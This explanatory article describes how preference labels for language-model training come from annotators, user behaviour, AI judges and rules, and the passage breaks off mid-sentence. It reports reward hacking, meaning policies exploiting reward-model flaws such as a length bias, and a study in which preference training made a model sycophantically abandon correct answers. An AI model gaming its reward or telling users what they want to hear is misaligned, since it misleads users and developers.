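# Preference labels from user behaviour and AI judges in place of human annotation

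## What is a preference label, and what can stand in for the person who gives it?

A preference label is a record that one answer to a prompt is better than another, or that a single answer is good or bad. Developers train language models such as ChatGPT and Claude on large numbers of these records, after first training them to predict text from the internet. A model trained only to predict text writes fluently but is a poor assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; last revised November 2026) shows one such model completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model gives the right name, but then continues with text about plant breeders' rights and the calendar of 2009. Training on preference labels helps such a model to answer the question and then stop.

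These labels usually come from human annotation, in which a company pays people to compare answers under written guidelines. This is slow and expensive, so developers have turned to cheaper sources. They log what users do with an answer, ask another language model to judge it, or write a rule that a program can apply without anyone reading the answer. Many of the resulting labels are weak labels, which are right more often than chance but less reliable than careful annotation.

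### One pair, one label

In an example from Lambert, the prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g. One answer opens "Golden swimmer, circling slow" and follows this constraint throughout. The other, which the model wrote without seeing the constraint, opens "In circles bright, the goldfish glides". If an annotator reads both and picks the first, the stored record consists of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

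Annotators usually do more than pick the better of two answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip company NVIDIA built a public set of about 40,000 labelled pairs. Three to five annotators judged each pair. Each chose one of six grades of preference, from the first answer being much better to the second being much better, or a seventh option if neither answer was usable. They also justified their choice in a sentence or two, and the project's rules barred them from using language models for help. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part.

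A preference label records only which of two answers the annotator prefers, so both may be right or both wrong.

### From labels to a trained model

No one can pay an annotator to read every answer a model writes during training, which may run to millions. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict what the annotator would have picked. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward r. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, connects these numbers to the labels:

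P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by three points has a 95% chance. These chances depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change them.

Training adjusts the reward model until it gives high probability to the labels that annotators chose. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to shrink, is −log P(chosen beats rejected). Suppose the model first scores the rule-breaking goldfish poem at 2 and the rule-keeping one at 1. It then gives the annotator's choice a probability of 27%, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 0.31 and the push much smaller, because the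 strength of the push equals one minus the probability the model gave the label. This is a problem for cheap labels, because a mistaken label on a pair that the model already orders correctly pushes harder than a correct label would.

The best-known early use of this method on a general assistant is InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine answers per prompt. Ranking saves effort because nine ranked answers yield 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by contractors whose rankings were in its training data, and 69.6% of choices by other contractors.

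With a reward model in hand, the developer can train the policy, which is the language model that will end up in the product. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score comes with a deduction:

score = r(answer) − β · log( P_policy(answer) / P_start(answer) )

P_start is the probability that the model gave the answer before this training, and β sets the size of the deduction. Without the deduction, the policy would drift towards odd answers that were not in the reward model's training data and that it scores too highly. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving the answer. The full procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The contractors preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model, which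 was trained this way, to those of the untuned GPT-3 85% of the time.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets from the labels to the policy without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result: for any reward, one can write down the policy that maximizes the score above. They turned the equation around, so that the reward of an answer becomes β · log( P_policy / P_start ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

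loss = −log sigmoid( β · log[P_policy(A) / P_start(A)] − β · log[P_policy(B) / P_start(B)] )

Here A is the chosen answer and B the rejected one. Training raises the probability of A relative to where it started and lowers that of B, with the largest changes on pairs that the policy currently has in the wrong order. A fixed file of pairs is enough for training, so the policy does not have to write new answers. The labels matter just as much as before, but they now act on the policy directly.

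Both methods need pairs, and product logs seldom contain them. A user who taps a thumbs-down has judged one answer and never saw the alternative. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for this case, Kahneman-Tversky optimization, named after the two psychologists whose work on how people weigh gains and losses inspired it. KTO takes single answers marked good or bad. It computes the same log-ratio as DPO and compares it with a reference point, which measures how far the policy has moved overall. Training pushes the log-ratio above that point for good answers and below it for bad ones. The developer can give good and bad examples different weights, which helps when one kind is scarce. When the researchers split existing preference pairs into separate good and bad examples, KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, and it could match DPO with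 up to 90% fewer good examples. Those tests show that the single-label format can work, but not that real users' thumbs ratings are accurate enough.

### What a paid label costs, and how often annotators agree

Lambert estimates that one piece of human preference data in 2026 costs about a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. The gap was narrower when GPT-4 was new. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) used list prices to estimate a cost of $0.67 for a label from a person and $0.06 for one from GPT-4, excluding the cost of training annotators. Six months later, *HRLAIF* (2024) put the cost at ¥6.3 for three people to label one pair and ¥0.32 for GPT-3.5 to label all nine answers to a prompt.

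These prices depend heavily on the difficulty of the task. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports 8.3 cents per human label and 0.1 cents per GPT-5.2 label for labelling TikTok comments as hate speech or not, which is a much simpler job than comparing two long answers. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to compare pieces of work from their own occupations, such as slide decks and spreadsheets, to evaluate models. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so at professional wages it probably cost well over ten dollars. Annotation also has overheads. Lambert puts a fairly small annotation contract at about $500,000 over six weeks, and the buyer should expect to discard a good part of the early batches.

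Paid annotators often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that the InstructGPT contractors who produced the training data agreed 72.6% of the time, while a separate group that had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. More recently, Patwardhan and colleagues measured 71% agreement among the professionals in *GDPval*. The tasks differ too much to show a trend, but expertise has evidently not eliminated disagreement. Choosing at random would give 50% agreement. If every pair had one right answer and annotators made independent mistakes, 73% agreement would mean that each annotator was right about 84% of the time. That is a generous reading, because some pairs have no right answer.

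On matters of taste, agreement between people is close to chance. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed on 56.0% of pairs. People are also inconsistent with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days and made the same choice 68.0% of the time. The sample is small, at 75 comparisons, but it shows a plausible pattern. Participants repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% of those they had marked "slightly better".

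Preference labels also depend on how the question is asked. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) had people score answers one at a time and, separately, compare them in pairs. The order implied by the scores did not match the direct comparison in 58% of cases. Ties inflate that number, since two equal scores count as a mismatch whenever the comparison produced a winner. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat separate thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of two answers as a direct comparison between them.

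Published datasets often look far more consistent than this. They tend to report weighted kappa, a measure on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, with large disagreements counting for more than small ones. Wang and colleagues report 0.890 for NVIDIA's pairs, but they calculated it after keeping only the three annotations per pair that agreed best and dropping pairs on which even those three were far apart. In its predecessor, *HelpSteer2* (2024), agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the team removed unreliable annotators and outlying ratings. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), which set out to study disagreement, found 0.389 for preferences in HelpSteer2 and 0.268 in another dataset, MultiPref. A cheap label is an alternative to a typical annotator's judgment, and the cleaned-up figures overstate how well typical annotators agree.

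### Three families of substitute

User behaviour is the cheapest source for a company that already has users. Some of it is explicit feedback, a judgment that the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers shown side by side. The rest is implicit feedback, which the developer infers from things that users do for their own reasons, such as copying an answer, skipping it or rephrasing the question. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, write the difficulty as a product:

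trace = liked × acted

Each term is 1 or 0. A copy appears in the log only if the user liked the answer and acted on it. A missing copy could mean that the user disliked the answer, or that they read it, were satisfied and moved on. The propensity is the probability that a user who likes an answer leaves a visible trace of it. It varies with the task, since people copy a good factual answer into their notes, but hardly anyone copies a good reply in a chat.

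A model judge is a language model that a developer uses to pick the better of two answers or to score one. The AI company Anthropic used this method at scale in 2022, having a model choose between answers according to a written list of principles. GPT-4 supplied the labels for public datasets such as UltraFeedback and Nectar in late 2023, and newer models now do much of this work. A judge costs little and its labels don't get worse through boredom, but it may consistently favour answers in its own style. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while model-made data has low noise and high bias. Noise means random errors, whose effect shrinks as data grows, and bias means errors that all lean one way.

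A rule can label pairs without anyone judging each one. In mathematics, a program can check the final answer and mark a correct solution as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected. For the goldfish poem, it can check the first letter of each sentence. The label is only as good as the rule, so a bad poem would pass if its sentences started with g. Some rules are only guesses, such as assuming that the stronger of two models wrote the better answer. *Users as Annotators* (2025) estimates that, on one dataset, an answer from a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen beat one from a half-billion-parameter version 98% of the time, but beat one from Llama 8B, a model of similar size, only 72% of the time. Always choosing the Qwen answer would therefore mislabel more than a quarter of the pairs with Llama.

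| Source | What the developer sees | What the developer infers | Cost per label | What goes wrong first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User behaviour | A thumb, copy, skip or follow-up message | The user found the answer good or bad | Close to nothing, given a product with users | Silence looks like dislike |
| Model judge | A verdict or score from another model | A careful person would choose the same way | Under a cent, by Lambert's estimate | The judge leans the same way every time |
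| Rule | A correct result, a constraint met, or which model wrote the answer | The answer that passes is the better one | Close to nothing once the rule exists | The rule misses what it does not test |

Datasets often mix these sources. For *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to search real conversations for messages in which users complained about an answer, and they made that answer the rejected half of a preference pair. GPT-4 also summarized what each user seemed to want and, in one version of the dataset, wrote the better answer.

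## How much error in the labels can training absorb?

Training can absorb a lot of random error in the labels, but very little error that consistently favours one kind of answer. Cheap labels usually contain both kinds of error, and overall accuracy doesn't show how much of each there is. Suppose the better answer is also the longer one in 80% of the pairs in a dataset. An annotator who picks the wrong answer at random 20% of the time and a program that always picks the longer answer are both 80% accurate. A reward model can learn what makes an answer good if it has enough of the annotator's labels, but it can learn only to measure length from the program's.

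### Random flips and consistent leanings

Let p be the share of careful readers who prefer answer A to answer B, and let e be the probability that a label flips by accident. The dataset then shows A winning at this rate:

observed rate = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

With e = 0.3 and p = 0.8, A wins 62% of the recorded comparisons. A is still ahead, so a reward model trained on many such labels will put the two answers in the right order, but with a smaller gap between their scores. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between two rewards equals the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which falls here from 1.39 to 0.49.

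A smaller gap takes more data to detect. A's lead over an even split has dropped from 30 percentage points to 12, which is 1 − 2e times its original size. Random error in an estimated rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so the developer needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² = 6.25 times as many labels. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves an error bound that implies the same multiple for a simplified policy, if training corrects for the flips. The multiple is 1.6 when 10% of labels flip and 25 when 40% do, and at 50% the labels contain no information. Seven labels at under a cent each still cost far less than one at a dollar, so random errors alone would rarely justify paying annotators.

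If a source picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the 95% confidence interval after 100 such pairs runs from about 50% to 70%, and the preference for length is barely distinguishable from chance. After 10,000 pairs, the interval runs from 59% to 61%. The extra data only makes the reward model's estimate of the bonus for length, 0.41 points, more precise. If the model adds that bonus to its score for an answer's other merits, it will give a shorter answer that 57% of careful readers prefer only a 47% chance of winning, and so wrongly rank it below the longer one.

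Reward hacking can then make the error worse, because the policy can lengthen its answer to almost any prompt. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that policy training amplifies such errors.

### Corrections that assume a single flip rate

A developer who knows the flip rate can build it into the loss. The simpler method is label smoothing, which trains on each pair in both orders and gives the recorded order more weight:

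smoothed loss = (1 − e) · loss(A beats B) + e · loss(B beats A)

This stops the model from becoming almost certain about any one label, which is useful when the label may be wrong, but it does not recover the original preferences. In the example above, flips had already lowered the 80% preference to 62%, and smoothing lowers it further, to 55%.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues propose a robust DPO loss, which subtracts the expected effect of the flips:

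robust loss = [ (1 − e) · loss(A beats B) − e · loss(B beats A) ] / (1 − 2e)

Averaged over the random flips, the robust loss equals the ordinary loss on clean labels, so the model's target is 80% again. The effect is visible on a pair where every careful reader would choose A and the model already gives A a 90% chance. In ordinary DPO, a flipped label pushes with a strength of 0.9 and a correct one with a strength of 0.1. If 30% of labels are flipped, the wrong labels push harder overall, by 0.27 to 0.07, and the model's probability for A falls. The robust loss raises the strengths to 1.65 for a flipped label and 0.85 for a correct one. Weighted by how often each occurs, the correct labels now push harder by 0.10, the same net push that clean labels would give.

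The correction doesn't restore lost information, so the developer still needs the extra data. The flip rate is also rarely known, so Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning it on held-out data. In their experiments on film-review text and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the robust loss performed better on noisy labels than either ordinary DPO or smoothing. But they had added the noise themselves by flipping labels at random, as the method assumes.

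Real labelling errors usually depend on the content of the answers. Suppose labels flip 10% of the time when the better answer is longer and 60% of the time when it is shorter, with the two cases equally common. The average flip rate is 35%. If 80% of careful readers prefer the better answer in every pair, it wins 74% of recorded comparisons when it is longer and 44% when it is shorter. Correcting both figures with the average rate changes the 74% to 130%, which is impossible, and the 44% to 30%. The figure for shorter answers was already below 50%, and the correction moves it further from the true 80%.

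*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* argues that errors in preference data are typically uneven in this way, since complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore trains a neural network to estimate a separate flip probability for each pair. That should help with labels that are unreliable on hard prompts. It is less clear how it could help when labels consistently favour longer answers, because the labels would look the same if readers really did like long answers. To tell these two cases apart, the developer needs some labels from a more reliable source.

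### Crude rules that vote

Weak supervision, in its original sense, combines many poor sources of labels in the hope that they make different mistakes. The developer writes short programs, called labelling functions, that each apply one crude rule, such as preferring the longer answer. Each function either picks an answer or abstains. A label model then estimates how accurate each rule is and combines their votes. It needs no correct labels to do this, because accurate rules agree with one another more often than inaccurate ones do.

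Suppose three rules are each better than chance and make independent mistakes. Rules 1 and 2 agree on 62% of pairs, rules 1 and 3 on 56%, and rules 2 and 3 on 54%. Two rules agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their accuracies a₁ and a₂ satisfy

2 · agreement − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

The three agreement rates give three such equations, and solving them shows that the rules are right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. The label model then weights each rule's vote by the log-odds of its accuracy, which are 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41. If rule 1 picks A and the other two pick B, the model favours A with 53% confidence.

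The calculation depends on the mistakes being independent. Longer answers tend to contain more numbers, so a rule that measures length and a rule that counts numbers will often be wrong together, and their agreement makes both look more accurate than they are. Panels of model judges have the same problem.

In *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) tried this method on four datasets of preference labels. Crowdworkers had labelled Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and mostly graduate students had labelled the small MT-Bench set. GPT-4 had labelled the other two, which were versions of UltraFeedback. For HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, the researchers kept the original labels on 1% to 10% of the data and removed them from the rest, apart from a test set.

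They then looked for features that chosen answers shared, and found that these answers tended to be longer, harder to read by a standard formula, less varied in vocabulary and more positive in tone, and to contain more numbers. They turned each feature into a rule that abstained beyond certain cut-off points. They also used GPT-4 to generate phrases that might mark a good or bad answer, and kept those that did so in the data. For HH-RLHF, they added rules against offensive, harmful and obscene words.

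Most of the rules were barely better than chance on HH-RLHF. The length rule was right 52% of the time, and the best rule, which avoided offensive words, was right 60% of the time but applied to only 1.3% of pairs. On MT-Bench, the length rule alone was right 70% of the time. The researchers combined the rules with Snorkel, a widely used label model, which they calibrated on the labels they had kept. The combined labels matched 53.0% of the deleted labels in HH-RLHF, 56.6% in UltraFeedback and 64.5% in a re-scored version of UltraFeedback. Even if all the errors were random, by the formula above training would need about 280 times as much data at 53.0% accuracy and 12 times as much at 64.5%.

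Hauptvogel and colleagues next trained reward models on the kept labels plus different amounts of weakly labelled data, starting with the pairs the label model was most confident about. The scores below are F1, which measures how well the reward model predicts the original labels on test pairs.

| Dataset | Original labels kept | Score without weak labels | Best score with weak labels (number added) | Score with all weak labels |
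|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 14,472 | 59.5 | 57.7 (956) | 52.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 1,448 | 53.1 | 54.1 (1,051) | 51.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 4,838 | 64.3 | 64.7 (476) | 58.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 968 | 58.1 | 60.8 (2,106) | 58.8 |
| UltraFeedback, re-scored | 5,726 | 71.6 | 73.5 (692) | 65.6 |
| UltraFeedback, re-scored | 1,146 | 65.1 | 68.3 (453) | 64.5 |
| MT-Bench | 898 | 71.2 | 78.2 (16,622) | 76.0 |

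Weak labels helped most when the researchers had few original labels and added only the most confident weak ones. With 7,000 or more original labels from HH-RLHF, every amount of weak data made the reward model worse. MT-Bench is the exception, since large amounts helped there. It had no spare pairs, so the researchers generated about 24,000 new ones with two 7-billion-parameter models. But the test set had only 386 pairs, and the score moved between 72 and 78 with no clear pattern as they changed the amount of data. They also used the same test pairs to choose the best amounts and to report results, so gains of a point or less may be luck.

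The test results should also be read with caution because the test labels came from the same source as the labels behind the rules. If GPT-4 favoured long answers when it labelled UltraFeedback, a reward model that learned to favour them would score well on the test. The study did not train a policy, which might have exposed such a bias. One of its examples shows how little the rules can detect. When the prompt asked what year Nebraska joined the union, the label model preferred the answer "What year?" to "1867".

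### A stronger model's answer over a weaker one's

A developer can also label a whole dataset by always choosing the answer from the stronger of two models. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that what matters is the difference in quality between the two answers, which they call the delta, and that neither model has to be better than the one being trained.

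A small experiment with bold headings shows the effect. The starting model wrote an average of 5.9 bold sections per answer. When the researchers trained it to imitate answers with three sections, the average fell to 4.4. When they used DPO to make it prefer answers with three sections over answers with two, the average rose to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. The model had learned the direction of the difference and went far past three sections. When both answers in each pair had three sections, almost nothing changed.

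The same thing can happen with quality. Geng and colleagues started from a partly trained version of Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute's own preference data used answers from models of up to 72 billion parameters and about $10,000 of labelling by GPT-4o. Geng and colleagues replaced that data with pairs of answers from two smaller models, always marking the answer from the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 as better than the one from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Training on these pairs raised the average score across 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the institute's data. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen itself scored only 57.5.

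Labelling the larger model's answer as the better one agreed with GPT-4o's verdict on 80.5% of these pairs. If the other fifth were random errors, training would need about 2.7 times as much data, which is a small increase given that the labels are free. The researchers also tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Gains grew with the quality gap between the paired models up to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Two pairings made the trained model worse, both with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen as the stronger model and a fairly large one as the weaker. The researchers suspect that in these cases training lowered the probability of answers better than any the trained model could write.

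They also prove that the method works in a simplified setting. Each model is an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that arrow and an ideal one. Training moves the student along the difference between the strong and weak teachers' arrows. If a is the cosine of a model's angle with the ideal, the student improves when

(a_strong − a_weak)(1 − a_student²) > a_student · overlap

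The overlap measures how closely the difference between the teachers aligns with the student's existing errors. Unrelated errors hardly overlap in a space with many dimensions, so even a small gap between the teachers is enough.

The Allen Institute soon used the method at scale. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open family of models trained partly to prefer answers from Qwen3 32B to answers from Qwen3 0.6B. For the version that reasons before answering, the average benchmark score started at 70.3. Training it to imitate the 32B answers lowered the score to 64.5, while training it to prefer them to the 0.6B answers raised it to 72.9. For the version that answers directly, these pairs raised the average from 51.9 to 57.6. Pairs judged by GPT-4.1 did about as well, at 57.4, and combining both kinds of pairs raised the average to 60.4. The GPT-judged pairs had given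 smaller gains until the team deliberately included worse answers to reject, which supports the idea that the contrast between answers matters.

It is less clear what the model learns from the contrast. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) tested this in mathematics, using pairs with every combination of right and wrong final answers. The starting model scored about 71.1%, and training on any of the combinations, even two wrong answers, raised this to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Most of the gain must have come from something other than the correctness of the final answer, and a developer who doesn't know what that is can't be sure it is harmless.

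### What else a fixed pair of models teaches

Two models differ in habits as well as quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how much those habits give away. Suppose the stronger model uses some feature, such as bullet points, in a share s of its answers and the weaker model uses it in a share w. Someone who looked only at that feature could then guess the chosen answer with this accuracy:

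accuracy = ½ + ½ · |s − w|

If the shares are 80% and 30%, the accuracy is 75% however many pairs the developer collects. This is the same problem as in the length example, with one such leaning for each habit on which the two models differ.

In real pairs, the chosen and rejected answers can differ greatly in style. When Qwen3 4B's answers were chosen over Qwen3 0.6B's, Curci and colleagues found that the chosen answer was longer in 82% of pairs, compared with 55% in a dataset built from many models and a judge. Two pairings of OLMo 2 models showed almost no difference in length, but one of them still differed in formatting. On mathematics prompts, a simple classifier given only features such as bold text usually identified which of the two models had written an answer, and for another pair of models it did so perfectly.

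These habits seem to do harm. Training a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on the judged, many-model data raised its average score by 4.8 points, while training it on pairs from two fixed models lowered the score by 0.1 points on average. During training, models learned to tell chosen from rejected answers far more accurately on the fixed pairs, but their benchmark scores did not improve to match, as expected if they were learning the habits. Mixing answers from nine models, still without a judge, worked better than fixed pairs for three of the four models tested, but much worse than the judged data.

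This conflicts with the findings of Geng and colleagues, who matched the performance of judged data on both Tülu 3 and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The two groups used different generators and mostly trained different models, so both results may hold. A developer would have to test a given pairing of generator and model to know whether it works.

A model can also learn behaviour from preference training that benchmarks don't detect. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. They asked the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged it with remarks such as "Are you sure?". It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards.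 The pairs of answers from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B caused most of the increase. The model switched 35% of the time when trained on those pairs alone, and 0.6% when the chosen and rejected answers were swapped.

The larger Qwen model gives in to such challenges 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, and Olmo 3 apparently learned this difference along with the others. But Blank and colleagues found no example of the behaviour in the data. Only 4% of the pairs were conversations with more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in just 11. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible did not reduce the effect. The effect grew with more data and needed at least 75,000 pairs to reach full strength. Pairs that GPT-4.1 had chosen from a pool of 23 models produced less than half the increase, probably because the chosen answers did not all come from one highly sycophantic model.

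Some biases are easier to remove once a developer has noticed them, but no one can filter for a bias they haven't thought to measure. For chat prompts, Ettinger and colleagues discarded pairs in which the two answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words. This lowered some mathematics scores at first, but the 7-billion-parameter model was better after the final stage of reinforcement learning.

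### Answers scored against text that people wrote

Another method, PUGC, takes its labels from text that people have already published, such as reviews, blog posts and forum answers (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content*). A language model writes a question that one of these texts could answer and checks that the text contains enough information to do so. The policy then writes several answers without seeing the text. A separate scoring model rates each answer using the text as a reference, and the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers form a preference pair.

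The method assumes that what people choose to write shows what they think a reader would want to know. A model still scores the answers, but it can compare them with the reference. In a test on 202 pairs of answers, adding the reference raised the scoring model's agreement with GPT-4 Turbo by about 8 percentage points. To avoid rewarding length, Tan and colleagues broke ties by choosing the shortest of the top-scoring answers and rejecting the longest of the lowest-scoring ones.

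A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on pairs from about 60,000 texts was tested on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own. The model won 35.9% of comparisons after a correction for length. The same model trained on UltraFeedback prompts, with the same scoring model but no reference text, won 26.6%. A less polished version of Mistral gained much less, winning 17.6% compared with 15.6%. The prompts also differed, so the reference text may not explain the whole gap.

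More source text helped a good deal, but its quality made little difference. Text from the relevant field also helped. For example, a model trained on Goodreads reviews beat one trained on general web text on questions about books. The method helped little in mathematics and programming, where the scoring model was weak and the collection had less relevant text.

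## What does a click, a copy or an upvote say about which answer is better?

People click on a search result partly because it is good and partly because it is near the top of the page. Copies and upvotes also depend on more than quality. A reward model trained on these signals will also learn the other influences unless the developer can remove them. Search engineers have studied this problem for more than twenty years, and later work on chatbots uses many of their methods.

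### Clicks depend on rank

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked the eye movements of students using Google to answer ten questions. The students looked at the first and second results about equally often but clicked the first far more. That could have been because Google put the better result first, so the researchers secretly swapped the top two results for some students and reversed the whole list for others. They also had judges rank the results by how promising they looked.

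When the judges preferred the first result, students clicked only that result 34 times and only the second twice. When the judges preferred the second result, students still clicked only the first 15 times and only the second 9 times. The researchers attributed this to trust in Google's ranking. Students also clicked on worse results when the whole list was worse, so a click does not show that a result is good in any absolute sense.

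A click is more informative when the user passed over another result to make it. People mostly read the list from top to bottom, so someone who clicks the third result has usually seen the second. Joachims and colleagues therefore labelled a clicked result as better than every unclicked result above it. If a user clicks results 1, 3 and 5, this rule produces three labels: 3 over 2, 5 over 2, and 5 over 4. The click on result 1 produces no label. The rule's labels matched the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. The labels were about as accurate on the swapped and reversed lists.

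Another rule assumed that a clicked result is better than an unclicked one directly below it. It did just as well on Google's own ranking, where it matched the judges 84.1% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 70.0% on the reversed lists. Google's order was usually right, so even a user who always clicked the first result without reading anything would have produced labels that were 62.4% accurate on that ranking.

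The rule about skipped results is also flawed, because every label it produces puts a lower result above a higher one. A ranker could satisfy all of these labels by reversing each list. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) point out in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* that rankers trained on such labels tend to reverse the order users saw.

### Giving more weight to clicks on results that few people see

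Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel use every click instead, and correct for rank with a method called inverse-propensity weighting. They start from a simple model of a click:

click = examined × relevant

Each term is 1 or 0, as in the formula for copies in chat logs. If a user looks at the result at rank k with probability p_k, a click at that rank counts as 1/p_k clicks.

Suppose everyone looks at rank 1 and one user in ten looks at rank 10. Over 1,000 searches, a result at rank 1 that suits 30% of users gets 300 clicks, and a result at rank 10 that suits 50% of users gets 50. Weighting divides each count by the share of users who looked at that rank, which gives 300 and 500, the number of users each result suits.

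To estimate these probabilities, the engineer swaps the top result with one from a random lower rank in a small share of searches. Suppose users click the same result in 40% of searches when it appears at rank 1 and in 10% when it appears at rank 5. Its relevance is the same at both ranks, so users must look at rank 5 a quarter as often as at rank 1.

In simulations, a ranker trained on unweighted clicks hardly improved with more data, while one trained on weighted clicks approached the quality of a ranker trained on complete manual ratings. Weighting did worse when there were few clicks, because a single stray click at rank 10 counts as ten. Capping the weights reduced this problem. The researchers then trained both kinds of ranker on 21 days of real clicks, about 7,200 in all, from a search engine for scientific articles. In a live test that mixed results from the two rankers, the weighted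 one won 95 searches, lost 60 and tied 102.

A later test on a much larger search engine was less encouraging. The Chinese company Baidu released records of 1.2 billion search sessions and expert ratings of almost 400,000 results. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, confirmed on part of this data that users strongly favoured the top ranks. Correcting for this made clicks easier to predict but did not reliably bring rankings closer to the experts' ratings. The choice of training loss and input features made much more difference.

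The corrections may have missed something about how real users behave, or the experts may have valued different things from the users. Either way, strong results in simulation did not carry over to this test, which is a reason for caution about methods tested only on simulated behaviour.

### Upvotes and the advantage of posting early

Kawin Ethayarajh, later the first author of *KTO*, and three colleagues applied similar reasoning to Reddit, a discussion site where users vote comments up or down. They built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (2023) from questions and answers in 18 forums on subjects such as cooking, engineering and law. An early comment has more time to collect votes, so its high score may only show that more people saw it. The researchers therefore counted one comment as better than another only if it was posted later and scored higher. If a comment posted at noon has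 40 points and one posted at three o'clock has 60, the later one is labelled better. If the scores are reversed, the pair gets no label.

This rule gave 385,000 labelled pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on them and on Anthropic's helpfulness data correctly predicted 72.8% of the labels in a test set, so a model can learn something from these labels. The size of the winner's lead also matters. On the cooking forum, a model trained only on pairs where the winner had at least twice the loser's score, with no more than five pairs per question, did better than one trained on the larger set. This was true even on test pairs with closer scores.

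The preferred comment in this dataset is always the later one, just as the preferred result under the rule about skipped results is always the lower one. If later comments tend to differ in other ways, such as by correcting earlier answers, a reward model may learn to favour those traits. Reddit votes are also not independent, because scores are public and a high score attracts more votes. A lead of 100 points is therefore weaker evidence than 100 people judging separately. According to the dataset's documentation, the preferred comment is also not necessarily the more factual one, since most comments cite no sources.

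### Why a missing copy is not a dislike

A list of search results or comments lets the developer compare a chosen item with others the same person could have seen. A chatbot usually shows one answer, with no alternatives to compare it with. The developer can take it as a good sign if the user copies the answer, although people also copy answers to check or criticize them. The developer learns much less when the user doesn't copy it.

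Suppose 60% of a chatbot's factual answers and 60% of its casual chat replies are good. Users copy 80% of the good factual answers but only 10% of the good chat replies, and they never copy a bad answer. The overall copy rates are then 48% for factual answers and 6% for chat replies. A model trained to treat every uncopied answer as bad would score factual answers eight times as high as chat replies, although both are good equally often.

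An uncopied answer also means different things in the two settings. Out of 100 factual answers, users leave 52 uncopied, of which 12 are good. Out of 100 chat replies, they leave 94 uncopied, of which 54 are good. The probability that an uncopied answer is good is therefore

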